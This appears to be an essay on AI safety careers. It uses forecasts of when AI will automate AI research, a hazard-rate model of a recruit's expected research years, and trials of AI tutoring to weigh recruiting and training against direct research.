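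METR's best-known measure of progress is the 50% time horizon. METR records how long people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI systems attempt the same tasks. A system usually succeeds at the short ones and fails at the long ones. Its horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. For example, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) discusses a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The model would fail about half of the tasks that take people that long, so nobody could rely on it for a job of that length. The horizon also doesn't measure how long the model itself works.

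AI time horizons, the length of tasks that models can finish, measured by how long they take a person, have grown quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could then measure. METR added much longer tasks for its latest update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would grow tenfold in a year and reach about ten working weeks, the length of the main MATS programme, by late 2027.

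The exact horizons are uncertain, but this has a fairly small effect on dates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a plausible error in the human times could make horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, so a 40-hour horizon could really be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 moves the date of any given horizon by only about four months in either direction.

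Equal proportional increases in the length of tasks AI can complete are not always equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Difficulty rose more regularly with length for longer tasks, so this unevenness affects the early part of the time-horizon trend more than the recent part.

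The measure also mostly covers tasks with checkable answers, which is a bigger problem for predicting the automation date. AI companies improve their models by rewarding correct answers in training, which is easiest in coding and mathematics. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities was concentrated in those two areas and may not extend to work that is harder to check. A model with a ten-week horizon might be able to carry out a MATS fellow's experiments but not choose the research question.

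### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Horizons could grow faster still if AI speeds up AI research. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026 investigating this. It examined internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed roughly 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks since October 2025 as before.

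The estimate is based on an index that combines scores from many tests. The index used to rise by about 15 points a year and has since risen by about 29 a year, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up.

Other analyses of the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. The public can't check the rest of the case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

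If the pace of progress has doubled, researchers must be getting far more than twice as much done, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Better models come from more computing power as well as better algorithms, and AI has mainly sped up the work on algorithms. For overall progress to double, algorithms must therefore be improving two to three times as fast as before. Improving them takes experiments as well as labour, and if both matter equally, the labour needed is the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times as much. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research goes faster, so Cotra's best guess for the present is about ten times as much labour, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve times.

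Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. METR (2026) points out that this is not eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. A standard economic model in which coding once took half of a researcher's time gives a lower, more cautious estimate of the rise in total output, a factor of about 2.8 (the square root of eight). This estimate counts only the help with code. Safety researchers at Anthropic presumably get much of the same help, since they write code for their experiments too.

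Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. Cotra explains that the company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much. In its November 2026 filing to go public, Anthropic first wrote that it might soon meet the threshold. In an amended version on 10 November, it said it had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. The statement is therefore partly a forecast, though Anthropic has unusually good data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July.

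Google DeepMind, by contrast, said in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, 2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

The two companies may be less far apart than this suggests. Anthropic said in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), so Claude did not lead about three-quarters of the work there either. The News International reported that by late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, was saying that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. AI is probably speeding up research at the leading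 companies, but the size of the effect is uncertain, and the best public estimate comes from only one of them.

### What the forecasts are about

The most detailed of the early forecasts is the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which puts the arrival of a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. That is roughly when a company would rather have automated researchers and no people than the world's best human researchers and no AI. People could still be useful after that, because a company might do better with both than with either alone.

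The group's methods give dates between February 2027 and mid-2028, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because several use the same data from Anthropic. METR's assessment was the biggest single reason for the new forecast. Less than three months earlier, the group's most bullish member, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. If the true speed-up is nearer 1.1 than 1.9, the forecast should return to later dates.

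Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, extrapolated from Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude leads. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his projection that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. This projection also depends on data from one company, and the trend may slow once only the tasks hardest to automate are left.

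Jack Clark gives a 60% chance of research with no human involvement by the end of 2028. This is a stricter condition than having a Superhuman AI Researcher, because a company could have a system able to replace its researchers and still keep them on to improve or check the results.

OpenAI has published goals instead of probabilities. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, and that it might totally fail. He gave no test for either, so whether OpenAI met the first goal depends on what one expects of an intern. GPT-6 Astra can finish about half of the week-long, well-specified tasks it attempts, which seems good enough for an intern with a clear assignment, but it would not be enough for one who had to judge which results mattered. According to Faisal,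 OpenAI's own data show the same weakness at judgement that METR found.

Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects slower progress, gave a median of 2040 for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026. In such debates, full automation usually means that AI can do all work, so AI research could still be largely automated much sooner. Davidson (2026) explains in *Updates from METR report* how such a gap could arise. AI might soon do all the labour in AI research, but a shortage of computing power for experiments could keep progress from taking off.

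Erdil and the AI Futures Project do disagree about when AI will surpass human experts, which is a more comparable event. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

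| Source | Event | Date or chance | Is it about alignment research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | A company would prefer AI researchers alone to the best human team without AI | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | No, AI research in general |
| Benjamin Todd | Claude does nearly all of Anthropic's research | Plausibly by the end of 2027 | No, AI research at one company |
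| OpenAI | An automated research intern, then a true automated researcher | Goals of September 2026 and March 2028 | No, AI research in general |
| Jack Clark | AI research and development with no human involvement | 60% by the end of 2028 | No, AI research in general |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 | No, work in general |
| *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* | Most capabilities research speeds up tenfold before safety research does | Expected | Yes, compared with capabilities research |
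| Chen and colleagues | Automated training against well-characterised faults becomes practical | Possible in the near term | Yes, but only one part of it |

None of these is a forecast of when AI will automate alignment research as a whole. The tenfold speed-up comes closest, but people could work ten times faster with AI's help while still doing much of the research themselves. Estimating a date has to start from a forecast for AI research, followed by a guess at how much earlier or later alignment research will be automated.

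If AI companies automate most of their research in 2027 or 2028, they will probably automate most well-specified alignment work at about the same time, and perhaps earlier. Finding a training method that raises scores on a safety benchmark is much like finding one that raises scores on a coding benchmark, and agents already do it in a few hours for a small fraction of a researcher's wage. Automating tasks that are hard to supervise could take several years longer. Models are still poor at designing evaluations, and even after they improve, people may keep such work for themselves because they cannot easily tell whether an AI system has done it well.

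## How do you calculate what a recruit is worth?

You can estimate what a newcomer will add before AI systems do most of the research by multiplying the chance that they finish training in time by the average number of years they would then have left. Someone who needs three years of training can expect about seven months of useful research under an early forecast of automation, and 16 years under a late one. Because this gap is so large, the case for recruiting depends mostly on the chance that automation comes late, unless a year of research is worth much more when automation is close.

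### The formula

A recruit's useful years are the time until automation minus the time spent training, but forecasts give only probabilities for when automation will happen. A reader of *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* (Gleave, Ortega and McGowan, 2024) complained that people hear "probably within ten years" as "in about ten years". Something that will probably happen within ten years could happen next year or take thirty.

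The simplest way to allow for this is to assume a constant hazard rate, h, which is the chance per year that automation arrives, given that it has not arrived yet. If the chance of getting through any one year without automation is 80%, the chance of getting through two years is 80% of 80%, or 64%, and for three years it is 51%. In general, a recruit with a training lag of L years finishes before automation with probability exp(−hL), or e (about 2.718) raised to the power −hL.

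Automation takes 1/h years to arrive on average. Under a constant hazard rate, the remaining wait is the same however long people have already waited, just as a gambler who has rolled a die ten times without a six still needs six more rolls on average. A recruit who finishes in time therefore has an average of 1/h years of research ahead, and:

expected years of research before automation = exp(−hL) / h

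### A fast case and a slow case

The fast case can use Jack Clark's estimate of a 60% chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, about 2.07 years from early December 2026. If automation arrives at a constant continuous rate h, then exp(−2.07h) equals the remaining 40%, and h is about 0.44 per year. This gives a 36% chance of automation in any one year, if it hasn't already happened, and an average wait of 2.3 years.

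The slow case uses Ege Erdil's median of 2040, which is about 13 years away. Dividing the natural logarithm of 2 by 13 gives an h of about 0.053, which means about a 5% chance in any one year and an average wait of 18.8 years.

| Training lag | Roughly whom it describes | Fast case: chance of finishing in time | Fast case: expected years | Slow case: chance of finishing in time | Slow case: expected years |
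|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | An experienced engineer who needs little new training | 90% | 2.0 | 99% | 18.5 |
| 1 year | A typical fellow, up to a first publication | 64% | 1.45 | 95% | 17.8 |
| 3 years | A technically strong entrant, up to independent research | 27% | 0.60 | 85% | 16.0 |
| 5.5 years | A doctoral student | 9% | 0.20 | 75% | 14.0 |

Both forecasts cover more than alignment research. The skills that take longest to learn also seem to be the hardest to automate, so the fast case probably undervalues people with long training.

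The slow case also overstates a recruit's value because the formula doesn't limit the length of a career. At this hazard rate, there is a 12% chance that automation takes more than 40 years, and the formula counts all of that time. If you count only research done by December 2036, the recruit with a three-year lag has 5.0 expected years in the slow case instead of 16.0. The fast case hardly changes, at 0.57 years.

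### What faster training adds

Suppose better teaching halves a three-year lag. Expected research then nearly doubles in the fast case, from 0.60 to 1.17 years, and rises by about 8% in the slow case, from 16.0 to 17.3 years.

The slow case gains more in absolute terms, 1.3 years against 0.56 in the fast case. Finishing a month sooner adds a month of research if automation hasn't yet arrived, and in the slow case it usually hasn't. Faster training is therefore worth paying for whichever forecast you believe. The proportional gain matters more when deciding whether to train people at all, because in the fast case it can make a recruit worth the cost when they otherwise wouldn't be.

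### Averaging the two cases

If the two cases seem equally likely, averaging the results gives a recruit with a three-year lag 8.3 expected years of research, 96% of which come from the slow case. For the fast case to contribute as much, a year of research in it would have to be worth 27 times as much as a year in the slow case. For the engineer with a three-month lag, it would have to be worth only nine times as much.

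Averaging the hazard rates first gives the wrong answer. The average rate is about 0.25, which would leave the same recruit 1.9 years instead of 8.3. Averaging treats uncertainty between two cases as a single case with medium risk, so it ignores that time without automation is evidence for the slow case. Someone who starts with even odds and sees no automation during three years of training should by then be 76% confident of the slow case.

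Many people's forecasts are as spread out as this mixture. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord recommends acting on a wide range of dates instead of choosing between short and long timelines. His own forecast is for transformative AI, meaning roughly AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. His median is 2038, and the middle 80% of his range runs from 3 years to 100. He sees only about a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years, so a project that takes five years to produce results keeps about 80% of its value. His examples of such projects include doctorates and the training of promising students. Ord guesses that when somebody's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI.

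### Whether research counts for more when automation is near

One reason to give the fast case extra weight is that fewer people will have worked on the problem before automation arrives. Another is that people can aim their work better, a point tlevin (2026) takes from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in *Timelines to what?*. If powerful AI comes soon, researchers already know which companies and countries are likely to build it and roughly how. If it takes until 2040, much of today's research may concern methods that nobody uses by then.

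tlevin counts work three times over in worlds where the most important decisions about AI fall before 2029, and at a third of its value where they fall after 2036, so the two ends differ by a factor of nine. These weights come from crudely reusing the answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 survey at Coefficient Giving, and tlevin says they may be totally wrong.

Applying a weighting factor of nine to the two cases has a modest effect on the value of a recruit with a three-year lag, with the fast case then supplying about a quarter of the expected value. The weighting has a larger effect on the gap in value between fast and slow learners. It raises the value of the engineer with a three-month lag from about 1.45 times that of the doctoral student to 2.3 times.

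Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours made a related argument in a comment on *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (Lawsen, 2023). Todd guessed that the AI safety community was growing by more than 40% a year and would still be growing by 10–20% or more when the main danger arrived, which would make a year of labour at the time worth 3 to 10 times as much as a year of labour a decade later. Growth of 10–20% a year multiplies the community's size by 2.6 to 6.2 over ten years, so the top of Todd's range requires faster growth.

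This argument discounts late years instead of whole scenarios. If research loses value at a rate of 15% a year because the field is getting more crowded, h increases by 0.15. The recruit with a three-year lag is then worth 2.7 years of today's research in the slow case and 0.29 in the fast one. The recruit is still worth more in the slow case, but by a factor of 9 instead of 27. Applying tlevin's weights as well would make the cases about equal, but it would count the crowding twice.

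Todd also pointed out that some research has to happen in sequence, so 100 people working for one year achieve far less than ten people working for ten years. Someone who thinks early, middle and late dates are equally likely might therefore want the community to split its effort among them 70%, 15% and 15%, respectively.

There are good arguments on the other side. Lawsen, then a careers adviser at 80,000 Hours, replied to Todd that people working just before powerful AI arrives will have a much better picture of what it looks like. Experienced researchers may also achieve more as the field grows, if most newcomers are juniors who need direction.

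Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future it saves is a good one, a consideration that most of this debate leaves out. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, compares worlds in which AI research is fully automated by 2027, 2035 and 2045. Two people at Forethought estimated how good the future would be if takeover were avoided. Their estimates were 29% and 54% higher for the 2035 world than for the 2027 world, mainly because sudden automation makes it easier for a handful of people to seize power. Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 world would then be worth as much as cutting it by about 1.3 or 1.5 points in the 2027 world. They warn that they could easily have reached a different ranking on another day.

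Forethought nevertheless concludes that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once should probably concentrate on early automation. Recruits need training first, and the 2027 scenario would leave little time for it, so outreach to students would be worth much less there than in the later scenarios. The best argument for giving the fast scenario more weight therefore applies to people who already have the skills. The extra weight adds little to the estimated value of a recruit, who could contribute little in that scenario.

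A recruit's value also depends on how dangerous you think AI is. *What timelines to act on*, by Delaney, explains that someone who thinks disaster is unlikely may expect most of the danger to come if AI arrives unusually early. If you think disaster is very likely, you may see the best hope in AI arriving later. Delaney also notes that people who prepare for early automation can change their plans if it comes late. Growing a community is an exception, because it takes years and can't be rushed at the end. That favours doing some recruiting now, even if you give early automation a lot of weight.

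None of these writers proposes a multiplier close to 27. So for a recruit with a three-year lag, the slow case should account for most of the estimate, unless you think that case is very unlikely, limit how many years of the career you count, or discount later research heavily.

### Longer training for better research

A person can often choose between starting research sooner and training longer first. Suppose five extra years of training would triple their output. If h is the annual hazard rate of automation, the delay reduces their expected research time to exp(−5h) of what it would have been, so the training is worthwhile only if 3 exp(−5h) is greater than 1. This requires h to be below ln(3)/5, or about 0.22, the rate at which there is an even chance of automation within 3.2 years.

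In the fast case, h is twice that, and training would have to multiply output by nine to be worth the delay. In the slow case, an improvement of about 30% would be enough. tlevin reports Greenblatt's forecast as a 25% chance of fully automated AI research by September 2028 and 50% by March 2031, which implies a hazard rate of roughly 0.13 to 0.15. At that rate, someone whose output triples after five years of training would produce, in expectation, about one and a half times as much research as they would without it.

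Gleave and colleagues say it typically takes about five years to learn to lead research, which involves generating ideas, picking the best and deciding how to respond to results. They think a PhD is usually the best training, largely because of the mentoring. Testing an idea can take six months, but a good adviser can tell students each week which ideas look promising, which gives them far more practice at judging ideas. Gleave and colleagues consider this path unattractive for someone who expects transformative AI within five years, but much better for someone who expects it in ten.

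The tripling is a guess by a commenter on their post, who noted that a few researchers produce far more than the rest. Nobody has measured it. If there were an even chance of automation within ten years, a five-year delay would remove 29% of the expected research time, but a person who tripled their output could still expect to produce more than twice as much research as they would have without the delay. A doctorate also delays research by less than its length suggests. Lawsen compares it to an entry-level research job and notes that Collin Burns wrote a notable paper in the second year of his.

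Lawsen used a public forecast on Metaculus, a prediction website, to work out how much a person would lose by delaying six years. In March 2023, the forecast gave a 9% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level abilities across the board, had already arrived, and a 41% chance that it would arrive after January 2029. Assuming AGI had not already arrived, the chance that it would come after January 2029 was 41/91, or 45%, so a delay would be worth it if it slightly more than doubled a person's impact.

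That calculation treats the chance of finishing in time as the share of its value that the delayed career keeps, which is exact only if the hazard rate is constant. Under a broad forecast, people who get through the first six years can then expect a longer wait than they could at the start, so the delayed career keeps more than 45% of its value. Tristan Cook, a commenter, agreed that personal fit matters a lot but objected to the conclusion in the post's title, arguing that fewer people should probably do PhDs than before because forecasts had moved earlier.

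A small change in how much early work counts can reverse the result. tlevin considers a two-year master's degree in public policy, starting in January 2027, that makes somebody 40% more effective until 2036. Greenblatt's estimates put 15% of the important decisions about AI before 2029 and 45% between 2029 and 2036. Going straight into a job scores 15 + 45 = 60. The degree scores nothing before 2029 and 1.4 × 45 = 63 afterwards, so it narrowly wins. But the job wins if work before 2029 counts for more than 1.2 times as much as later work. If it counts three times as much, the job scores 90 and the degree still scores 63.

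The formula is less sensitive than this when it counts an unlimited career, because better training then improves many late years of work. If you average the two cases but stop counting in December 2036, training that triples output after five years gives 5.4 years' worth of research, against 5.0 for starting now. It gives less than starting now if the fast case is weighted more than about 1.5 times as heavily as the slow one. Crowding also reduces the advantage of training. If research loses value at 15% a year, the same training beats starting now by less than 10% even in the slow case. Someone considering a long course of training therefore needs to believe both that automation will probably come late and that their research in the late 2030s will still matter.

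### The cost of mentors

Training also takes time from people who could be doing research. Suppose a recruit takes a tenth of a senior researcher's time, about four hours a week, and the senior does as much research as three trained newcomers. The research lost in each year of training is then 30% of what one trained newcomer would produce in a year.

With a three-year lag in the fast case, training lasts 1.7 years on average, because automation often cuts it short. Training uses 0.50 newcomer-years of work and yields 0.60, for a net gain of 0.10. A one-year lag gives a net gain of 1.21, and a 5.5-year lag gives a net loss of 0.42. The net gain falls to zero at a lag of about 3.3 years. In the slow case, mentoring hardly matters, since the net gain is 15.1 newcomer-years with a three-year lag and still 12.6 with a 5.5-year lag.

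The assumed tenth of a senior's time is too high for some recruits. Gleave and colleagues think most people need at least an hour every other week, which is about an eighth as much. At this minimum, even the 5.5-year recruit yields a small net gain in the fast case, about 0.12 newcomer-years. Doctoral students also get much of their teaching from professors who would not otherwise work on alignment, so that teaching takes little time away from alignment research.

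Recruits who take longer to train are harder to justify when mentors are the bottleneck, as Teichman's interviewees said they were, because the mentor could have trained a faster recruit instead. In the fast case, a mentor who spends three years training one person can expect 0.60 years of research in return. A recruit who needed only one year of training would be expected to produce 1.45 years and would leave the mentor free to take on another.

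### Whether to grow the field or do the research

Ord asked a similar question in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), about risks that threaten to destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. According to Ord, research on a distant danger is often badly aimed, because it may address the wrong risk or take an approach that later proves useless. Others might also have done the work anyway, or better tools might later have made it easy. Ord thought specific research done then might plausibly have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

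Recruiting people, improving their skills and correcting the field's direction do more good early, because the benefits have longer to build up. Ord guessed that such work could be worth ten times as much, and that an early hour spent building a movement might produce a hundred hours of labour later. There were still reasons to do some research early, since it could show whether a risk was credible, give the subject academic standing and attract people. Some research also has to go through many stages in order, though Ord was least sure how much this mattered.

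In 2014, surveyed experts gave a median date of 2040 for roughly human-level AI, and a leading subgroup gave 2050. Ord expected the best career advice to change over the following decades, from building the movement, to gathering flexible resources, to specialist technical work. There is still time for the earlier steps if AI progress is slow, but if it is fast, the field has already reached the last step and there isn't time for an hour of recruiting to produce a hundred hours of research.

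An earlier argument for recruiting, 80,000 Hours' *The haste consideration*, went further and held that resources for improving the world are vastly more valuable if you have them sooner. If each committed person takes two years to recruit another, starting two years earlier doubles the eventual number. But this works only while there are plenty of people left to persuade. Reducing Suffering's *The Haste Consideration, Revisited* points out that once growth levels off, an early start mostly means reaching full size sooner. Growth had already slowed in effective altruism, the movement through which many people came to AI safety, from more than 50% a year around 2010 to about 10% by 2018–2020, according to *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong*.

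Later writers built formal models of the choice between growing a movement and doing direct work. Sempere (2020), in *Labor, Capital, and the Optimal Growth of Social Movements*, adapted the economics of how much a country should save, adding recruitment as a second way to invest. Cotton-Barratt, in *How valuable is movement growth?*, modelled the same choice, and later added that for some problems the ideal community may be quite small, because extra people make it harder for the core group to coordinate.

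*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents the model that bears most directly on AI. In it, a single funder can save money or spend it on influence or on research, which includes trained researchers as well as knowledge. The chance that AGI goes well depends on how much influence and research the funder has built up when it arrives, and the model averages over possible arrival dates. If safety is hard, the funder should spend about 35% of its money a year when the median arrival date is 2030, but only about 5–7% when it is 2050. Actual spending at the time was at most 3%.

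This model also allows for diminishing returns, which the formula ignores. Cook and Corlouer assume that doubling a year's spending on research makes research grow only 23% faster. If spending rises in line with the number of researchers, one more researcher adds about 30% of what the average one does, and every figure in the table should shrink accordingly. The 23% is a rough guess. Cook spent as little as five minutes on some of the model's inputs.

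In a second version, a community chooses each year between building capacity, for example by training and hiring, and using that capacity for direct work ("crunching"). *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) compares two forecasts, with medians of 2027 and 2039. A community that was certain of the wrong forecast would gain 18% or 45% by switching to the right plan, depending on which forecast was wrong. It would gain almost nothing from changing its confidence by less than ten percentage points. If that holds for recruiting, funders need to know whether the fast case is likely, but they gain little from arguing over whether its probability is 40% or 45%.

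### Recruits who drop out or would have come anyway

The formula applies only to people who complete the training. If a quarter of recruits never produce useful research, the expected years of research fall by a quarter in both cases, but mentors still spend the same amount of time. With the mentoring time given above, a three-year recruit in the fast case then becomes a small net loss. The formula also counts every year of research equally, though AI assistants may make the last years before automation the most productive. It leaves out anything a person does after automation, which is the subject of a separate dispute.

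A bigger correction is for people who would have entered the field without the programme that recruited them. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* describes a 2023 survey by Coefficient Giving of people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. 60% of respondents named a programme or organisation funded by Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team among the top four influences on their careers. But the team found some of the respondents through those same organisations, and a programme can be an important influence on someone who would have entered the field without it.

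The individual stories Bergal collected vary a lot. Neel Nanda nearly accepted a full-time job at the trading firm Jane Street but spent a year on AI safety internships instead. Catherine Brewer, who now works on AI governance grants, guessed that she came to AI safety perhaps six months sooner because she knew people in Oxford who were thinking about it.

A programme adds all of a recruit's research years only if the recruit would otherwise have spent their career in another field, such as finance. If it only shortens their training from three years to one, it adds 0.85 years of research in the fast case (1.45 minus 0.60) and 1.8 in the slow case (17.8 minus 16.0). The slow case is then worth only about twice as much as the fast one, and giving research in the fast case slightly more than double weight would make them equal. Early automation should therefore matter more to funders of programmes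 that mostly speed people up than to funders of programmes that reach people who would never have joined.

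## Do AI tutors and assistants help people learn faster?

AI can probably cut the time it takes to learn established material, such as machine learning and mathematics, by about a fifth if learners use it for explanation and practice. Learners who let it do the exercises often end up knowing less than people who had no AI. The estimate of a fifth is a rough conversion, because most trials compare test scores after a fixed period of study instead of measuring how long people take to reach a standard. There is much less evidence on research taste, the slowest skill to learn.

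### How AI can help or get in the way

A student who gets stuck on a proof may have to wait days for a teacher. An AI tutor can point out the mistake within seconds, explain the step in simpler terms and write more exercises on the same point. The student spends less time stuck or going over things they already know.

But the tutor can also do the exercise, and then the student misses the practice. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) models this trade-off. In the model, a student divides their effort between reading about a topic and writing an essay on it, and learns from both. An AI tutor helps the student learn more from each hour of reading, which gives them a reason to read more. But if AI writes the essay, the student's own effort no longer improves it, so they read less, write less and learn less.

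They then ran an experiment with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the US. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar technical topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT, and about 70% of that group did. Everyone then took a test without AI. The group with access scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the control group, which averaged 56.3%. A week later, the gap was 3.9 points and the control group averaged 50.0%, although a gap that small could more easily be due to chance.

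Results varied with how students used ChatGPT, which the averages don't show. Most asked it to explain things, and they were still ahead a week later. The 9% who had it write for them handed in much better essays on the day, but lost that advantage when they wrote another essay unaided. This group was small and its members chose how to use ChatGPT, so the result is only weak evidence about the effects of delegation.

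### Trials in which AI helped

The most direct evidence on speed comes from a Harvard physics course. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Gregory Kestin and colleagues randomly assigned students to learn a topic either in class or from an AI tutor in their rooms, then swapped the groups the following week. According to KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time*, fewer than 200 students took part, and they learned more than twice as much with the tutor as in class, in less time.

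Kestin's team designed the tutor carefully. They gave it the correct solutions, and it revealed them one step at a time, encouraging students to try each step first. The comparison classes were also good, with students solving problems together and getting feedback. But the trial covered only two lessons, with a test right after each, and staff supervised the AI sessions over Zoom. Some of the time saved may also come from letting students work at their own speed, which a textbook allows but a class doesn't.

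A much larger trial, reported in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), covers material closer to what a new alignment researcher has to study. It included 7,200 students in 55 classes, some at graduate level, on subjects that included statistics, optimisation and machine learning. Instructors designed AI tools for their own classes, such as coaches that answer with questions and tutors that set practice problems. The researchers randomly chose which classes would use the tools immediately and which would wait a term.

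On exams taken without AI, scores in the classes with the tools rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other classes, which would move a student in the middle of the class past about one classmate in ten. The true effect could be anywhere from almost zero to twice as large, and the trial was too small to show which kinds of tool worked.

In one-hour sessions, AI tutors can also match human ones. In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) gave 2,383 people practice tests for the GRE, a graduate school entrance exam. Between two tests, participants spent an hour with an AI tutor, an expert human tutor or videos on unrelated subjects. AI tutoring raised scores by about 6 percentage points more than the videos did, and results for AI and human tutors differed by 0.6 points. The cheapest AI tutor cost 7 cents a session, while the researchers put a human tutor's rate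 at $75 an hour.

The people who watched videos did no practice in that hour, so the trial does not show that an hour with an AI or human tutor is better than an hour with a book of exercises. It does show that an AI tutor can replace a human one for exam preparation.

It is also unclear how long such gains last. *Development and Preliminary Evaluation of a Teacher-Supervised AI-Assisted Closed-Loop Learning Model* describes an eight-week trial with 386 students in an animal physiology laboratory course. The AI-assisted group averaged 94 on the final exam, compared with 89 for the other students. In the next course, the gap was less than two points and could easily have been due to chance. People who learn machine learning to do research need gains that carry over to that research.

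### Trials in which AI did harm

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports an experiment on mathematics practice with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. One group used an ordinary chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4, another used a version that drew on guidance from teachers to give hints instead of answers, and a third had only books and notes. During practice, the chatbot group did 48% better than the group with books, and the hints group did 127% better. In a later exam without AI, the chatbot group did 17% worse than the group with books.

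The hints group scored about the same in the exam as students with no AI, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the magazine of the business school where several of the researchers work. The safeguards prevented the harm, but students learned nothing extra, even though the tutor more than doubled their performance in practice. A course that judged its AI tutor by students' exercise scores would have misjudged both versions.

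Programmers can also learn less when they use AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied developers who had to learn an unfamiliar programming library, an everyday task for anyone starting empirical alignment research. According to Anthropic's account of the study, the 52 participants, mostly junior engineers, wrote two features with the library, and a randomly chosen group had an AI assistant that could produce the correct code on request. In a quiz straight afterwards, people with the assistant averaged 50% and people without it averaged 67%. The assistant saved about two minutes out of 25, a difference that was not statistically significant.

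The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. People without AI ran into more errors while they worked, and the researchers suspect that this group learned to debug by fixing them. Debugging skill matters in alignment research, where a bug can produce a result that looks like a discovery, and for anyone who plans to supervise AI systems that write the code.

How people used the assistant made a large difference:

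| Way of using the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating code, then asking questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asking for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asking only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Delegating all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Delegating more and more | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
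| Having AI debug or check the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

These groups are tiny, and better programmers may have asked better questions. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that avoid the second problem by steering people towards one way of using AI. In four, learners who had hints, structured prompts, written advice or a requirement to take notes scored 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations higher on later tests than learners who used the same AI freely. In the fifth, written advice led students to paste in fewer questions but did not improve their exam scores. In the sixth, a tutor designed to guide students taught them no more than ordinary ChatGPT did. Steering learners towards good use therefore often helps, but not always.

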